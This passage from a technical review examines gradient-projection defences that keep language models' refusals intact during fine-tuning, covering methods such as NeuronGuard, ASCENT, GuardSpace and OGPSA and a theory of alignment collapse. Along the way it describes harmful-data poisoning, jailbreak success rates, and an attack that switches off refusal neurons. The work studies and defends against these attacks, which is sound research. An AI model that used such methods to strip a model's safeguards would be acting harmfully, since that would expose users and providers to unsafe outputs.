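Another way to save computation is to train on only one objective at each step. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with video generators in *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute*. At each step, they chose at random between teaching the model to reproduce a subject's appearance and preserving its ability to generate motion. The cosine between the two gradients soon fell to nearly zero without any projection, although both gradients remained substantial, so they considered gradient surgery unnecessary.

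This is less likely to work with poisoned data. Appearance and motion are compatible goals, so a model can get better at both. If two losses have no minimum in common, training on a weighted sum of them settles where the weighted gradients cancel and so point in exactly opposite directions. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine between the gradients stayed negative throughout training when 25% of the data was harmful. Lisa also alternates between the two kinds of data, and it had the highest attack success rate of the defences in the table.

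### NeuronGuard: choosing at random which gradient to change

SafeGrad always changes the user gradient, so a conflict slows only the user's task. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead picks one of the two conflicting gradients at random, projects it, and adds it to the unchanged other one. In the two-weight example, half of the steps would be SafeGrad's $(3.5, -1.5)$. The other half would be the full user gradient plus the projected safety gradient, about $(3.15, -2.23)$, which lowers the user's loss by 13 and the safety loss by 0.92.

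Gao and colleagues say this ensures that both objectives always make progress, but the second kind of step doesn't guarantee it. If the user gradient were three times as long, $(6, -9)$, the step would raise the safety loss by about 1.08. The random choice gives up SafeGrad's first-order guarantee on some steps in exchange for faster learning.

Projection is one part of NeuronGuard, whose main purpose is to make refusals survive attacks on the finished model, including one that switches off the neurons most involved in refusing. During fine-tuning, NeuronGuard finds these neurons, switches them off and trains the model to refuse without them, so that refusals depend partly on other neurons. Gao and colleagues found conflicts in a large fraction of training steps on harmless film reviews, whereas Yi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02. NeuronGuard's more demanding safety loss may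 explain the difference.

Their ablation is a more direct test of projection than SafeGrad's, because it changes only how the gradients combine. The figures are averages over ten runs for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the reviews.

| Version | ASR, five jailbreak attacks | ASR, neurons switched off | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients added without projection | 10–15% | 80% | 59% |
| Both gradients projected | 6–17% | 22% | 66% |
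| One gradient projected at random | 0–1% | 4% | 92% |

The ablation supports projection as part of NeuronGuard, where it seems to make a very large difference to both safety and the user's task. But an accuracy of 59% is barely above chance for a choice between two labels, and SafeInstr, which simply adds safety training, kept the same task at 93.8% in Yi and colleagues' tests. The result for projecting both gradients is even harder to explain, since to first order that step can't raise either loss. Something beyond first-order conflict, perhaps an unsuitable learning rate for those versions, must account for part of the gap. The ablation also provides little evidence about ordinary replayed refusals, and none of the user data were poisoned.

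### ASCENT: correcting the update and recalibrating

Projection usually works with a single safety direction for the whole model. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, use several directions for each weight matrix. They start from a safety score $S$, which Llama Guard assigns to the model's own answers to harmful prompts, so here higher is safer. They then split the score's gradient for each matrix into components:

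$$\nabla_W S = \sum_i \sigma_i E_i,$$

where the $E_i$ are perpendicular directions and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each. ASCENT keeps the strongest 32. For each, it computes how far the user's update moves along that direction, $c_i = \langle \Delta W_{\text{user}}, E_i \rangle$, and replaces it with

$$z_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } c_i \ge 0, \\[2pt] \dfrac{c_i}{1 + \lambda w_i^2} & \text{if } c_i < 0, \end{cases} \qquad w_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

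ASCENT keeps the parts of an update that raise the safety score and shrinks the parts that lower it, with more shrinking along the strongest directions. It corrects the finished update rather than the gradient, so the optimiser's rescaling can't undo the correction.

ASCENT also adds safety training. Every 16 steps, it recomputes the directions from 50 harmful prompts and makes a small, fixed-size update that raises the safety score. Qi, Wang and colleagues chose this interval because the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was still above 0.8 after 16 steps for every combination of model and task. With an interval of 24 steps, the attack success rate was about 4 points higher.

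They also tested the first-order approximation that all of these methods depend on. They moved the weights in various directions, used the gradient to predict the change in safety, and compared the prediction with the measured change on new harmful prompts. For moves of the size that ASCENT uses, the correlation was 0.92 with Llama Guard as the judge and 0.84 with GPT-4o. When they doubled the size, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.68. The approximation therefore works well for single small moves but gets noticeably worse as they grow.

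Two control experiments address the question that SafeGrad's comparison does not answer. Both use ASCENT's harmful prompts, judge, schedule and size of safety move, but fine-tune on the user's data in the ordinary way between recalibrations. The table gives average changes, in points, relative to plain fine-tuning for two models on four harmless tasks.

| Version | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|
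| Regular moves along the full safety gradient | −15.5 | −12.7 |
| Regular moves along the 32 strongest directions | −13.6 | −6.6 |
| The same moves plus the corrected user update (ASCENT) | −24.4 | +0.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether ASCENT corrects the user's update, and the correction accounts for a difference of almost 11 points in ASR. This is the best evidence in these experiments that correcting the user's update has a benefit that more safety training doesn't provide.

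The size of the effect is hard to explain from the formula, though. Qi, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, and the values of $w_i^2$ add up to 1, so the correction can at most halve a harmful component. If all 32 directions were equally strong, it would shrink each by only 3%. It also isn't clear why removing part of the user's update would raise the task score by 7.5 points. The results don't include a test of over-refusal either. ASCENT left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ASR of 2.5% to 9.5%, well below the 24.0% it had before any fine-tuning, so the model may have become more likely to refuse requests in general.

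### Choosing orthogonal data in advance

A provider could avoid changing the updates at all by selecting training examples whose gradients don't conflict with what it wants to keep. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, do this for general abilities such as mathematics, not for refusals. They average the gradients of 300 to 500 general examples into an anchor, $g_{\text{ref}}$, and score each candidate example by

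$$\text{Orth}(x_i) = 1 - |\cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}})|.$$

A score near 1 means that training on the example should barely affect the model's general abilities. To save computation, the method calculates the gradients on a small model from the same family. A learned policy then picks groups of examples, and the large model trains on them as usual. Selecting data for Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter model added about 8% to the computation. Using the large model's own gradients added 1,400% and improved its GSM8K accuracy by only 0.3 points.

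After training on all of the medical, legal and financial data, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.3% on GSM8K. It scored 65.1% after training on a random tenth of the data and 68.5% on a selected tenth, so most of the benefit came from training on less data. The method also replays general examples, and replay again seems to matter more for retention than avoiding conflicts. GSM8K accuracy was 68.2% with replay but no orthogonal selection, and 66.8% with orthogonal selection but no replay. Selection mainly helped the model learn the new subjects.

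For refusals, the anchor would be the safety gradient. The score would need to change, because it penalises agreement as much as conflict and would discard examples that strengthen refusals. More seriously, Guo and colleagues found that harmless training sets with low conflict damaged refusals about as much as sets with high conflict. This suggests that a single safety gradient, computed before training, misses much of what refusals depend on.

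## Which gradient directions have to be protected?

A-GEM and SafeGrad protect one direction per step, the average gradient of a batch of safety examples. This average can hide a conflict when the examples need opposite changes. Suppose the loss on a harmful request that the model should refuse has gradient $(1, 1, 0)$, and the loss on a harmless look-alike that it should answer has gradient $(-1, 1, 0)$. Their average is $(0, 1, 0)$, which has no component along the first weight, the one that controls whether the model refuses or answers. A user gradient of $(3, 0, 2)$ is at right angles to this average, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged. To first order, the step then lowers the loss on the harmful request by $3\eta$ and raises the loss on the harmless one by the same amount.

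The average gradient also represents only the prompts in the batch. An alternative is to protect a subspace, which contains several chosen directions and every combination of them. But fine-tuning on the user's task can't change the model along a protected direction, so protecting each one may make the task harder to learn.

### Gradients from old answers

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (OGD), from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), stores gradients from the old task and removes everything in their span from each new gradient:

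$$\tilde{g} = g_{\text{user}} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_{\text{user}} \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the stored gradients. OGD finds them with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the stored gradients one at a time and subtracts from each the part that lies in the span of the earlier ones. If OGD stored both safety gradients in the example, the user gradient $(3, 0, 2)$ would become $(0, 0, 2)$. Neither safety loss would change, but first-order progress on the user's loss would fall to 4/13 (31%) of its original value.

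Unlike A-GEM, OGD also removes the part of an update that would improve safety. For example, a user gradient of $(0, 3, 2)$ has a positive dot product with both safety gradients, so the step would lower both safety losses, but OGD still cuts the gradient to $(0, 0, 2)$.

OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs, which *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2022) warns against confusing with gradients of the loss. In the one-weight model of a refusal from the discussion of elastic weight consolidation, the loss gradient has size only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, but the logit is $w$ itself, so its gradient is still 1. An average of loss gradients therefore mostly reflects the refusals the model is least sure of, whereas output gradients don't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

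Protecting every output on $n$ examples takes $n \times c$ gradient directions, where $c$ is the number of outputs. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position of each answer. The variant of orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) stores only the gradient of the correct answer's logit. OGD also keeps only a random subset of the old examples, according to *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*.

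Even so, *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that memory and work per step grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, 250 gradients would contain 1.75 trillion numbers. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive in deep learning. LoRA makes storage more practical. For one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 8, 250 gradients contain about 16.4 million numbers, roughly as many as the matrix itself.

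### Inputs to each layer

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) uses each layer's inputs to find the directions to protect. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Every row of $\delta x^{\top}$ is a multiple of $x$, so the old task's gradient rows all lie in the span of its inputs to that layer. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) calls the main part of this span the core gradient space, and GPM keeps new updates perpendicular to it.

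To build the space, GPM runs old examples through the trained model and collects the inputs to each layer. It then uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ranked by strength, and stores the strongest ones as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Each later update becomes

$$\Delta \tilde{W} = \Delta W\,(I - \Phi\Phi^{\top}), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta \tilde{W} x = 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ in the span of } \Phi.$$

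For those inputs, the layer's output stays the same however large the update is, whereas OGD's guarantee holds only to first order. If the first layer's outputs don't change, the second layer's inputs don't either, and so on through the network. GPM drops the weaker directions, so small errors remain. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) therefore claims only that later updates do not significantly alter the old representations. Once GPM has the directions, it needs no stored examples, and storing 100 directions for a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 409,600 numbers.

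How much GPM interferes with learning the user's task depends on which directions it protects as well as how many. Protecting 100 random directions out of 4,096 would remove about 2.4% of the gradient's squared length on average. But harmful requests and mathematics problems share common words, grammar and a chat template, so their inputs probably have many strong directions in common, and protecting those could remove far more. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) argues that blocking every protected direction completely is too restrictive. It instead weights each direction by importance, so that training can still make some updates along the less important ones.

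*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) applies the input-based idea to refusals. Its method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through the safety-aligned model and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix $X$. It then builds a projector $P$ onto the null space, the directions in which those inputs have no component, and multiplies the LoRA update $BA$ by $P$. The layer computes $(W' + BAP)X$, where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. Since $PX = 0$, training $B$ and $A$ can't change the layer's output on those prompts. GuardSpace also initializes $B$ and $A$ from the components of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts.

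After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its average rate of harmful answers was 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, a method that penalises updates along harmful directions. Mathematics accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 26.0% with AsFT. Both parts of GuardSpace contribute to these results. The exact guarantee needs a null space, which may not exist once the prompts contain more tokens than the layer has inputs. Without one, a provider would have to treat very weak directions as empty.

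### Protecting general ability from safety training

The same algebra can also protect general ability during safety training. Safety training can make a model worse at following instructions or recalling facts, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as forgetting too. Its method, OGPSA, projects the safety gradient away from directions that general ability depends on.

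OGPSA takes 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes one loss gradient for each set from a small batch, and uses Gram–Schmidt to turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions, dropping the second if it nearly repeats the first. With these directions as the columns of $U$, each safety step uses

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}.$$

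Sun and colleagues prove that, to first order, this is the fastest way to lower the safety loss without changing either of the two general losses. The gradients change with the weights, so OGPSA recomputes the directions every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation.

They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised training and then with preference optimisation. The table shows the models' scores on four of the ten tests, in per cent, where higher is better.

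| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Plain | OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B: before | Plain | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing toxic prompts (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

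The headline figure for OGPSA is an "average gain", the percentage change in each of the ten scores since before safety training, averaged over the tests. It rises from 33.98% with plain training to 42.74% with OGPSA on Qwen, and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. Because the changes are relative, a small change in a very low score can shift the average a lot. On Qwen, the rise on SimpleQA from 0.53% to 3.03% accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for 15.8 points, more than the whole increase of 13.2, because the other scores fell on balance.

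The instruction-following scores are better evidence. OGPSA prevented almost all of the drop in these scores on Qwen and more than half of it on Llama. But Llama also learned less safety with OGPSA. Its refusal rate on toxic prompts was 13.6 points lower than after plain training, so it may have kept some of its ability because it changed less overall.

Replay did worse than OGPSA here. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the same training kept Qwen's SimpleQA score at 3.5%, but its refusal rate on toxic prompts rose only to 35.2%. One general example per safety example was probably too many. If a provider instead replays safety examples during a user's fine-tuning, heavy replay could slow learning of the user's task.

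The experiments also test whether protecting separate directions works better than protecting one average. With preference optimisation on Qwen, two directions scored 63.4% on instruction-following, against 61.0% for a single gradient from the mixed examples. With supervised training, the single gradient did about equally well (63.4% against 63.0%). Helpfulness and truthfulness may conflict too little for averaging their gradients to lose much information. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look similar should conflict more.

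The source of the directions had a larger effect. In supervised training, protecting the helpfulness direction alone left SimpleQA at 1.2%, while protecting the truthfulness direction alone gave 3.7%. A direction from 200 GSM8K problems gave 3.4%, although mathematics problems don't test factual recall. So a direction may protect abilities that its examples don't test, and a provider can't tell which ones from the examples alone. GPM, which Sun and colleagues also tried in supervised training, raised instruction-following from 57.3% to 61.9% but SimpleQA only from 0.8% to 1.1%.

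### When the gradients seem to agree

A-GEM and PCGrad act only when two gradients have a negative dot product. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this test can miss the harmful part of a gradient. The researchers studied why models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, even when their safety training includes helpful answers to such prompts.

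Suppose a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. Along one direction that refusal training uses heavily, the loss gradient is 1 for the helpful answer and 1.5 for a refusal. A training step on the helpful answer with learning rate $\eta$ then lowers that answer's loss by $\eta$ and the refusal's loss by $1.5\eta$, so both responses become more likely but the refusal gains more. The gradients have the same sign, so a method that acts only when gradients conflict would not change the step. Removing this direction from the helpful example's gradient prevents the step from favouring the refusal, and the model can still learn the helpful answer along other directions.

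Chen and colleagues checked the general form of this condition on held-out look-alikes during training. It held for 69.5% to 76.1% of them, depending on the model and training stage. Prompts that met it more strongly tended to benefit more from projection, though the correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33).

GOAL finds the refusal directions from 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. It computes a separate gradient for each example, stacks the gradients into a matrix and keeps the 10 strongest directions from its singular value decomposition. During safety training, it removes these directions from the gradients of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and leaves all other gradients unchanged. GOAL also uses a contrastive loss to push the internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart.

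Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing directions by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same data with each method, without the contrastive loss. The table shows how often the model answered look-alike prompts, averaged over five test sets.

| Method | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.5% |
| PCGrad (acts only on conflicts) | 85.2% |
| Removing the average harmful gradient | 86.2% |
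| Removing the 10 strongest directions | 87.4% |

Safety scores were about the same for all four. PCGrad did no better than plain fine-tuning, which fits the explanation that most of the harmful coupling doesn't appear as a conflict between gradients. The 1.2-point advantage of ten directions over one is small, though it appeared on all five test sets. Projection worked better when combined with the contrastive loss, giving 90.9%, compared with 86.3% for the contrastive loss alone.

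A subspace is of little use if it covers only the prompts that produced it. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the subspace from two other collections of harmful prompts, and the full method still scored 90.3% and 90.1%. The contrastive loss alone scored 86.3%, so the rebuilt subspaces provided most of the original subspace's benefit.

It is less clear how specific the directions are to harmful requests. The 10 strongest accounted for 78% of the squared length of the gradients for harmful prompts paired with refusals. The figure was 57% when the researchers paired ordinary harmless prompts with the same refusals, and 29% when they paired those prompts with helpful answers. So part of the subspace represents the repetitive wording of refusals, whatever the prompt.

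The study also measured how much AdamW undoes the projection. After AdamW rescaled the projected gradients, 3.6% to 4.7% of their length lay in the refusal subspace again, which was 84% to 89% less than without projection. AdamW therefore weakened the projection only slightly in these runs.

Chen and colleagues trained models to refuse less often, so their result doesn't directly show how to keep refusals during a user's fine-tuning. But it adds to the evidence from Guo and colleagues that refusals can be lost even when gradient conflict is low.

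### Do safety directions exist separately?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that a provider can find directions that are specific to safety and not shared with general learning. For each weight matrix in five Llama and Qwen models, they took the difference between the aligned and base versions and treated the strongest directions of that difference as a candidate safety subspace. They repeated the analysis with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

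In their first experiment, they fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. The subspace held about the same share of both changes, whereas a subspace specific to safety should hold a larger share of the harmful one. The strongest directions had more effect than random directions, but they increased both mathematical skill and harmfulness.

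In the second experiment, which comes closer to a defence, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on data that was 20% harmful and then removed the candidate subspace from the weight change. Harmfulness fell, but only about as fast as when they removed random directions, and mathematical skill fell faster.

They next looked for safety directions outside the candidate subspaces by measuring how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. All the overlaps were larger than chance. In the aligned models, the changes from mathematical and harmful training overlapped most, whereas a distinct safety subspace should have produced a large overlap between the changes from alignment and harmful training. Finally, they compared the models' internal activations on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more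 with each other than with those for the mathematics problems.

These results are strong evidence against defences that compute a subspace once from a difference in weights and use it to filter the update after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA works this way, and it was the least effective defence in Alssum and colleagues' runs on poisoned data.

These results are weaker evidence against projection during training. If a provider removes directions after training, the model loses what it learned along them, but a model that trains under the constraint can learn the task along other directions. The overlap measure also ignores sign. Two weight changes can point in opposite directions within the same subspace, and a one-sided method such as A-GEM can treat them differently.

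The models trained only on safe answers are also a poor source of safety directions. The Llama 2 7B version had learned rather little safety for a subspace to capture. It scored 3.54 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned model.

### Useful without being exclusive

The best reply to Ponkshe and colleagues is that projection can work even if the protected subspace isn't used only for safety. The subspace has to contain most of the weight changes that would damage refusals, while leaving enough directions outside it for the model to learn the user's task. If it also contains directions that the task could use, protecting it reduces task performance, and the size of that reduction matters.

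Ponkshe and colleagues note that some directions strongly affect refusals in a given model at particular layers, and say this is compatible with their findings. They dispute the further claim that these directions form a stable subspace that a provider can edit without affecting anything else.

Their own figures suggest that a shared subspace can still matter more for safety than for the task. In the aligned Llama 2 7B, the strongest half of the candidate directions retained about 52% of the rise in harmfulness from harmful training, while a random half retained about 21%. For the gain in mathematics, the shares were roughly 60% and 50%. That gain was only ten points, so its shares are imprecise, but the strongest directions seem more distinctive for harm than for mathematics. The second experiment is evidence against this, because removing these directions from a mixed update did not reduce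 harmfulness any faster than removing random ones.

Methods that compute their directions from safety examples have done better. In ASCENT's controlled comparison, correcting the user's update lowered the attack success rate further than safety training alone did, without reducing the task score. GuardSpace gave fewer harmful answers than its rival and had slightly higher mathematics accuracy. These results suggest that gradients and activations from prompts are a better source of directions than the difference between two sets of weights, which mixes refusals with everything else the model learned in alignment training. Both results could still hold if the protected directions also affect behaviour unrelated to safety.

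A more direct test would fine-tune a model several times, protecting a different subspace of the same size each time. Three would come from safety gradients, layer inputs and weight differences, and one would be chosen at random. If the random subspace protected refusals equally well, the benefit would come from restricting weight changes in general. The test should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a subspace built only from harmful prompts doesn't protect the model's willingness to answer harmless ones.

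## Do protected directions stay the same as training goes on?

Gradient Projection Memory and GuardSpace choose which directions to protect before the user's training starts, then keep them fixed. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fixed directions give only temporary protection. In their account, training on harmless data at first moves the weights almost at right angles to the directions that refusals depend on, but the curvature of the user's loss then bends the path towards them. That would explain how harmless data can damage refusals even when its gradient barely conflicts with the safety gradient. However, their main theorem is about ordinary training, without projection, and projection blocks the movement it describes.

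### How the path of training can bend

Springer and colleagues assume that safety training has fully succeeded, so the safety loss has no slope at the starting weights. A small change $\Delta\theta$ then raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safety examples, as in elastic weight consolidation. Their argument needs three conditions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

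1. A few directions carry nearly all the sensitivity. The largest $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. The user gradient starts almost at right angles to these directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, $\lVert P g_{\text{user}} \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. The user's loss bends the path towards them. If $H_{\text{user}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, $\lVert F^{1/2} P H_{\text{user}}\, g_{\text{user}} \rVert \ge \gamma$.

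With very small steps, the weights move at velocity $-g_{\text{user}}$. The gradient changes as they move, which gives the path an acceleration of $H_{\text{user}}\, g_{\text{user}}$. After time $t$,

$$\theta(t) - \theta_{\text{safe}} \approx -t\, g_{\text{user}} + \frac{t^2}{2} H_{\text{user}}\, g_{\text{user}}.$$

If the user gradient is exactly at right angles to the sensitive directions, the first term contributes nothing along them. The second moves the weights along them by an amount that grows with $t^2$. The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with the fourth power of time:

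$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert F^{1/2} P\, \frac{t^2}{2} H_{\text{user}}\, g_{\text{user}} \right\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the movement grows in proportion to $t$ and the damage in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by only 4.

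A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$, the user's loss is $-b - \kappa ab$, and both weights start at zero. At first only raising $b$ helps the user's task. Once $b$ has grown, raising $a$ helps too, so after training for a short time $t$, $b \approx t$ and $a \approx \kappa t^2/2$. With $\lambda = \kappa = 1$, the safety loss is about 0.0002 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.0032 at $t = 0.4$.

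In practice the initial overlap won't be exactly zero, so movement from the overlap will be larger at first. The fourth-power growth can appear only after movement from the bending exceeds it and before the approximation breaks down.

### Two problems with the stated bound

In their main text, Springer and colleagues give the damage as at least proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$. This counts the curvature twice, because the third condition already includes $F^{1/2}$ in $\gamma$. In the two-weight example $\gamma = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\kappa$, so the true loss, $\lambda\kappa^2 t^4/8$, is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. The proof in their appendix also gives $\gamma^2 t^4$. The fourth power is still correct, but the extra $\lambda$ would mislead anyone using the formula to compare models. Doubling $\lambda$ in the example doubles the damage, but the stated formula would quadruple it.

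A gap in the proof matters more. It subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the bound can fall below zero. This can really happen. Change the safety loss in the example to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa b^2\right)^2.$$

At the starting point it has the same slope and curvature as before, so all three conditions still hold with the same values. But the safe region is now a curved valley, and ordinary training, with $a \approx \kappa t^2/2$ and $b \approx t$, runs along the bottom, where the fourth-power term cancels.

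Springer and colleagues consider this possibility in a second appendix, where they let the sensitive directions rotate during training. Rotation subtracts $\rho t^2$ from their lower bound on the movement. They say the fourth-power law still holds if $\gamma > \rho$, though their inequality seems to need $\gamma > 2\rho$. The curved valley rotates too fast to meet either condition. The law therefore holds only when the sensitive directions turn slowly compared with the bending of the path, so the three conditions alone do not make damage "structurally inevitable".

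### What changes when every step is projected

Suppose a provider removes the sensitive part of every step, using the fixed projection $P$ from the start of training. The weights then move at velocity $-(I-P)\,g_{\text{user}}$, so

$$P\left(\theta(t) - \theta_{\text{safe}}\right) = 0 \quad \text{at every time } t.$$

Curvature in the user's loss, however large, does not move the weights along the protected directions, so if fixed projection fails, it must be for another reason. In the first version of the example, $a$ stays at zero and the safety loss never rises.

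Fixed projection can fail if the protected directions rotate during training. In the curved valley, it holds $a$ at zero while $b$ grows, so the model climbs the valley's side and the safety loss reaches $\lambda\kappa^2 t^4/8$. The loss again grows as the fourth power of $t$, this time because of the shape of the safety loss, and projection does worse than ordinary training. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could avoid this problem by continuously updating the projection. But their proof treats rotation as a correction that weakens the result, whereas under projected training rotation has to cause the rise in safety loss.

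Finite training steps can also weaken refusals, at least with methods that project the gradient and then rescale it with AdamW, or that prevent a rise in the safety loss only to first order. The provider may also have protected the wrong directions, in which case the model can stop refusing even if every weight update stays outside the protected subspace.

In theory, the directions stored by orthogonal gradient descent should barely rotate in an extremely wide network, because training hardly changes the weights and the gradients of the network's outputs stay almost constant. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* proves its guarantees in this setting, and finds that the method protects old tasks less well in less heavily oversized networks, where the gradients vary. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) trained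 increasingly wide networks on sequences of tasks and concluded that practical architectures aren't wide enough for this effect to reduce forgetting. Some rotation is therefore to be expected, but neither paper shows how fast it would happen in a language model.

Methods that protect layer inputs face their own version of the problem. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, write the change in a layer's output, before its activation function, as

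$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W h_0 + \Delta W \Delta h,$$

where $h_0$ is the layer's original input on a harmful prompt and $\Delta h$ is the change in that input. Projection sets the middle term to zero. If earlier layers change $h$, the first term remains, and so does the last, because the projection covered only the old inputs. (Peng and colleagues drop the last term as second-order.) As with Gradient Projection Memory, exact projection of every layer would avoid this on the stored prompts, so the problem arises when a method leaves some matrices free or discards weak directions.

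The CWAC method computes a projection once, before training. Throughout training, it also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal, measured on harmful prompts. On all four models, combining the two parts gave fewer harmful answers than using either alone. The projection alone still beat most rival defences, so the fixed directions still had some use. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' good results with GuardSpace, which also uses a fixed projection.

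### Does overlap predict the damage?

Springer and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They first estimated the safety Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after randomly compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first condition requires. Part of this drop was guaranteed, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

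They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. SamSum is a dataset of dialogues and their summaries. "Alpaca, selected" contains 100 examples that other researchers had chosen for having gradients similar to those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: full | LLaMA: full | Qwen: LoRA | LLaMA: LoRA |
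|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice (risky) | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Medical advice (bad) | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

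Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, $\Delta W^{\top} F \Delta W$, for each fine-tuned model, where $\Delta W$ is the flattened and compressed weight change and $F$ is the original Fisher matrix. Under full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful one, and the ordinary harmless datasets scored substantially lower. With LoRA, the relation between dataset type and overlap score was unclear. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. This is a serious limitation because most of the work on protecting refusals uses LoRA.

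The selected Alpaca examples are the most difficult case for the theory, which is supposed to explain why harmless data can damage safety. They contain nothing harmful, yet they raised LLaMA's harmfulness score to 3.70 under full fine-tuning, and the overlap score didn't clearly separate them from data that did little damage. The overlap score worked for the financial and medical sets, but these train the model to give bad advice, so their effect on safety is less surprising. GSM8K also raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42 despite belonging to the low-overlap group. LLaMA with LoRA stayed at 1.10 after both SamSum and GSM8K, which contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

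Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle the central claim, because the score uses only the finished weight change. It can't show whether the path bent towards the sensitive directions during training or headed there from the start. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bending term, which they say takes too much computation, and they didn't compare the growth of the damage with $t^4$.

### The order in which drift and damage appear

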